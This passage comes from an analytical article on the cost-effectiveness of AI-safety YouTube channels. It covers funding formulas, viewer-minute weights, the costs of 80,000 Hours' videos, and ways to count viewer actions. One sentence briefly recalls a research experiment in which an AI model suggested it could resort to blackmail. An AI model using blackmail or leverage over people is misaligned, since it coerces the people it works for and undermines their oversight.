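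Model Republic is critical of the AI industry, and it bases its case on links rather than payment records. Urban Legend declined to comment. The campaigns consisted mainly of short posts promoting articles, so they don't show that the industry was paying for explainer videos. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is paying influencers to convince you to use ChatGPT*, OpenAI has also paid influencers, but to promote its product.

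Regulators may do little when creators hide such payments. *Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy* (Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley, 2026) describes a California investigation into posts by influencers who did not disclose that a candidate for governor had paid them. The regulator closed the case without fines.

A publicly known grant can still create a conflict of interest. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose philanthropy was Rational Animations' largest known funder, also invested early in Anthropic. Political groups backed by rival AI companies and their allies say the regulation that safety campaigners want would favour Anthropic. "AI 2027" lead author Daniel Kokotajlo told reporters that campaigners weren't trying to help AI companies, but he saw a real risk that many of them were "too cozy with AI companies" and reluctant to propose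 solutions that would hurt them.

### A price for attention

In September 2025 Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried to work out which channels gave funders the most for their money. Their study, *How cost effective are AI safety YouTubers*, started from the viewer-minute and added three weights:

value per dollar = (views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × agreement) ÷ cost

The audience weight is 1 for a random person in the world and rises for viewers with more influence or more useful skills. Most values fall between 1 and 10, but Abramovitch suggested that an audience of only the US president might deserve a billion. Fidelity measures how well a video conveys an important message, and the average Miles video scores 1. If someone would trade two minutes of another video for one minute of a Miles video, the other video scores 0.5.

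The agreement weight runs from −1 to 1 and depends on what the person calculating it wants viewers to hear. A funder who most wants people to change careers might give 0.5 to a video calling for a pause in AI development and −1 to a video urging companies to build AI as fast as possible.

By this measure, good channels produced roughly 150 to 300 weighted minutes per dollar. Abramovitch estimated that a dollar would buy about 10 minutes if funders paid people the average global wage to watch, or about 8 minutes of advertising on YouTube or during the Super Bowl. These comparisons overstate the channels' advantage because the 10 and the 8 are unweighted, while a channel with a combined weight of 3 needs only 50 real minutes to score 150. The advertising figures also leave out the cost of making the adverts, which has the opposite effect.

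The highest scores went to channels that earned some of their own money and to well-made videos of 5 to 30 minutes. Rational Animations ranked eighth with or without the weights. Abramovitch attributed this to its budget, which he said was larger than everyone else's combined.

Abramovitch subtracted revenue from costs, so a podcast that cost $750,000 and earned $500,000 counted as costing $250,000. If it had earned $750,000, its counted cost would have been zero and the formula would have given no answer. A channel that supports itself may be the best bargain, but a funder has less reason to give it money.

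### Working out Miles's score

For Miles, the study first estimated 31.6 million viewer-minutes at a cost of $1 million, or about 32 minutes per dollar before weights. Abramovitch had found records of about $300,000 in grants over three years, so he assumed $100,000 a year for ten years. Miles replied with his channel's viewing records, an estimate for his Computerphile videos and his own figure for his funding, which he got by asking an AI research tool. The answer changes a great deal with what one counts:

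| What is counted | Viewer-minutes | Cost | Minutes per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| The study's first estimate | 31.6 million | $1 million | 32 |
| All his videos, with his time paid | 143.7 million | $1 million | 144 |
| His own channel only, grants alone | 46.4 million | $300,000 | 155 |
| All his videos except the earliest, grants alone | 121.2 million | $300,000 | 404 |
| All his videos, grants alone | 143.7 million | $300,000 | 479 |

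The figure in the last row is 15 times the figure in the first. The study gave Miles an audience weight of 12, so if the other two weights are 1, his weighted score rises from about 380 in the first row to about 5,700 in the last.

The $1 million was meant to include Miles's unpaid work. Abramovitch argued that a project shouldn't look cheap just because its maker is living on savings, since that person could have been earning money elsewhere and won't work for free forever. He applied the same reasoning to Michaël Trazzi's short clips. Trazzi counted four weeks of grant money, or $8,000, but Abramovitch counted all 13 weeks of work at the same rate, or $26,000.

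The $300,000 may also overstate the grant money spent on the videos, because Miles used some of it for other projects, according to a commenter familiar with the fund. But it leaves out donations from viewers, and neither figure includes what Computerphile spent on filming.

The minutes and the dollars should cover the same work. An estimate that counts only grants should exclude the early videos Miles made before he had any, which gives 404, while one that includes every video should also count his unpaid time, which gives 144. Trazzi found a worse mismatch in the entry for the Future of Life Institute's podcast. The entry compared the podcast's cost with 17 million views, but most of those views were for the institute's short films about killer drones and nuclear war. The podcast itself had about 1 million.

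### What 80,000 Hours got for its money

80,000 Hours has published costs for the first two long videos on its AI in Context channel. The last two rows of this table convert watching into time spent reading its website, which the charity uses as a standard of comparison:

| | "AI 2027" | "MechaHitler" |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost, staff time included | About $160,000 | About $174,000 |
| Watch hours by late December 2025 | 1.4 million | 419,000 |
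| Reported cost per watch hour | $0.11 | $0.39 |
| Cost if watching is worth 1/3 as much as reading | $0.33 | $1.17 |
| Cost if watching is worth 1/300 as much | $33 | $117 |

Even these costs depend on the price put on staff time. In September 2025, Aric Floyd had put the cost of the "AI 2027" video at $126,000, with almost the same amount for filming but less for staff. For the second video, $174,000 divided by 419,000 hours is $0.42, not $0.39, so the charity must have used slightly different totals.

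The charity itself gave the range of 1/3 to 1/300. It thought viewers were less likely than readers to be people it wanted to reach and probably paid less attention. But they were also less likely to have found 80,000 Hours some other way, which makes each viewer more valuable. The second video cost about three and a half times as much per hour as the first, but choosing 1/3 or 1/300 changes the price a hundredfold. A funder would learn more from narrowing that range than from recording the costs more exactly.

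80,000 Hours said that even at 1/300, the videos would be among the cheaper programmes it considers worthwhile, but it didn't say what the others cost. The cost per hour watched also falls as people keep watching, because the charity has already paid for the videos.

### Are all minutes equal?

Jeff Kaufman, a reader of the study, said he would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour-long video. If everybody watches to the end, the introduction produces 200 million minutes of viewing and the long video 240 million, so the formula ranks the long video higher. Kaufman argued that a good speaker says the most important things first.

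Abramovitch wasn't sure about that choice, but he would prefer 5 or 6 million people watching for an hour to 100 million watching for two minutes. That is 300 to 360 million minutes compared with 200 million, so he seems to accept that a minute of a long video may be worth somewhat less, though he thought the difference was small enough to ignore.

Michael Dickens, another reader, thought it was large, and suggested using the logarithm of the time each person watches. Suppose one person watches for an hour and 30 others watch for two minutes each. Both add up to 60 viewer-minutes. If each person counts as ln(1 + minutes), the first scores about 4 and the 30 together score about 33. Dickens couldn't apply this to the channels because the study had no data on individual viewers. He ranked them by views per dollar instead, and Trazzi's clips came first by a wide margin, with 217. AI in Context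 had 36, Miles 7 and Rational Animations 5. (Dickens used the study's original figures, so Miles's score is too low.)

Counting views per dollar probably overstates the value of short clips as much as counting minutes overstates the value of long videos. Drew Spartz, who makes long videos, pointed out that advertisers pay 10 to 100 times less for a view of a short clip, and that makers of short clips have trouble getting viewers to buy anything, let alone join a protest. Advertising rates have the advantage that evaluators can't adjust them to suit themselves. But they reflect how likely viewers are to spend money, and a student who might become a good researcher may have very little.

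Matt Brooks, who commented on the study, doubted that a single video of any length leads anyone to act. He thought a clip was valuable for getting the recommendation system to show its viewers more on the subject. Trazzi's figures for his most popular TikTok clip give some idea of how often that happens. It had 1.4 million views, and about 15% of viewers watched to the end. 11,000 people, or 0.8% of the views, followed his account, though following an account shows little commitment.

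Two other commenters cited figures on lasting effects. Otto Barten cited the Existential Risk Observatory's 22% rate for lasting changes of mind. Martin Percy, who makes interactive films, cited a test of his own video course in resuscitation, in which people who took the course did 29% better after six months than people taught face to face. Neither figure shows whether the second minute of a video is worth as much as the first.

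### Paid views and personal weights

Some podcasts buy adverts to attract more viewers. Trazzi suspected one had done so when an episode had 20,000 views but only 50 likes, a small fraction of the usual rate. He thought such views showed only what advertising costs. Chen saw nothing wrong with spending money on finding viewers as well as on making videos, and the study counted the adverts as a cost. But if the audience weight stays the same, a minute from someone who was shown an advert counts as much as a minute from someone who chose to watch. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, objected that people who hadn't chosen a video might have very little interest in it. Chen agreed that their viewing time was usually worth less, but how much less remained an open question.

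The weights can change a score more than any of this. Abramovitch gave Trazzi's longer videos a combined weight of 0.2, and Trazzi gave them 2.7, more than 13 times as much. To support his number, Trazzi mentioned people in the field who had discovered AI safety through his podcast. Abramovitch thought Miles's weight should be even higher, because people kept naming Miles first in the informal poll. Abramovitch invited readers to copy the spreadsheet and enter their own values.

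That is a fair answer if each funder is making a private decision, but it means the study can't give one ranking for everyone. Someone who thinks AI risk is a distraction could give every channel a negative agreement weight, and the most efficient channel would then count as doing the most harm per dollar.

A formula based on minutes can also reward choices that many funders might dislike. Spartz once made a video about an experiment in which an AI model suggested it could resort to blackmail. Few people watched it until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in the research paper. The video went on to get 10 million views. The new title wasn't a simple lie, but the formula counts the extra minutes in full unless somebody lowers the fidelity weight.

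Jamie Harris raised a different problem, which matters most to anyone funding beginners. The study looked mainly at channels that already had an audience, so it left out people who spent a year making videos that nobody watched. If one new channel in five succeeds and produces 200 minutes per dollar, while the other four cost the same and produce almost nothing, a funder who backs all five gets about 40 minutes per dollar. (The numbers are invented.)

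Yet people soon used the study to raise money for beginners. Mox, one of the groups that later presented the Frame Fellowship, advertised a three-month fellowship for 20 emerging creators on the grounds that each dollar "yields approximately 120 viewer minutes". The study included no such estimate for newcomers, and Abramovitch had written that it shouldn't cause large shifts in funding. Chen, who co-wrote the study, later founded the Frame Fellowship with Singh. He had an interest in the results, though he had argued openly that the field should have more videos.

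### Counting what viewers do

One commenter compared viewer-minutes to the number of bed nets a malaria charity hands out. Donors care about nets because they prevent malaria, and they can look up roughly how many cases a net prevents. Nobody knows how many viewer-minutes it takes to lead one person to become a researcher or write to a politician.

The best example of a video that led to action that can be counted is *This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You*, which the channel Siliconversations made with ControlAI in May 2025. It repeatedly urged viewers to email their representatives using a tool on ControlAI's website. By the time the video had about 80,000 views, viewers had sent more than 2,000 emails, or at least one for every 40 views. Rational Animations' video with ControlAI had 1.4 million views but led to far fewer emails, according to Trazzi, who had spoken to people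 at ControlAI, so its rate must have been below one email per 700 views.

Trazzi proposed replacing minutes in the formula with views multiplied by the share of viewers who do what the video asks. He would add one weight for the kind of video the field most lacks and another for original ideas, because someone who has seen four videos about "AI 2027" probably gets little from a fifth. He acknowledged a weakness in this proposal, since a viewer can send an email in 17 seconds, while a career change may take years and begin with a video that asked for nothing. He therefore thought it made more sense to compare podcasts with podcasts and explainers with explainers.

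The founder of Lens Academy has since advised creators to count how many people click through to a course each month. He runs one of the courses they would be linking to, an online course on AI risk. A video with a million views and a click rate of 0.1% sends 1,000 people to a course, while one with 100,000 views and a rate of 2% sends 2,000 (these numbers are also invented). He warned creators not to raise the count by asking viewers to do something easier and less useful.

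He also suggested that a creator could offer a free half-hour lesson on keeping your job as AI improves, which would give that advice and then introduce students to the risk of extinction from AI. The lesson might be useful, and the two subjects are related. But someone who clicked on it for career advice could reasonably feel misled, even though their click would count as a success.

Percy wanted videos to ask viewers the same question at the beginning and the end. This would measure changes of opinion at low cost, but it would have all the weaknesses of other pre-post studies, and most YouTube viewers would miss the second question because they leave before the end.

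The Frame Fellowship has taken nearly the opposite approach. Singh's first lesson from the 2026 course was to focus on inputs, such as making more videos and testing more ideas, and to expect results to follow. That is sensible advice for someone learning to make videos, but it gives a funder no way to tell whether the course is working. Trazzi, one of the fellows, did produce a countable result by organising a protest of more than 200 people outside the offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

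In December 2025, 80,000 Hours admitted that it wanted viewers to act on what they had learned but wasn't sure how. Chana Messinger, who wrote the charity's review of its first two videos, called measuring their effects the team's biggest open question. By the following November, the charity had more to suggest. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (2026) lists seven projects for people who can't change careers, and argues that large majorities already want companies to develop AI more carefully but don't yet treat it as a top priority. If later videos sent viewers to a project like these, 80,000 Hours could calculate its cost per participant instead of per hour watched.
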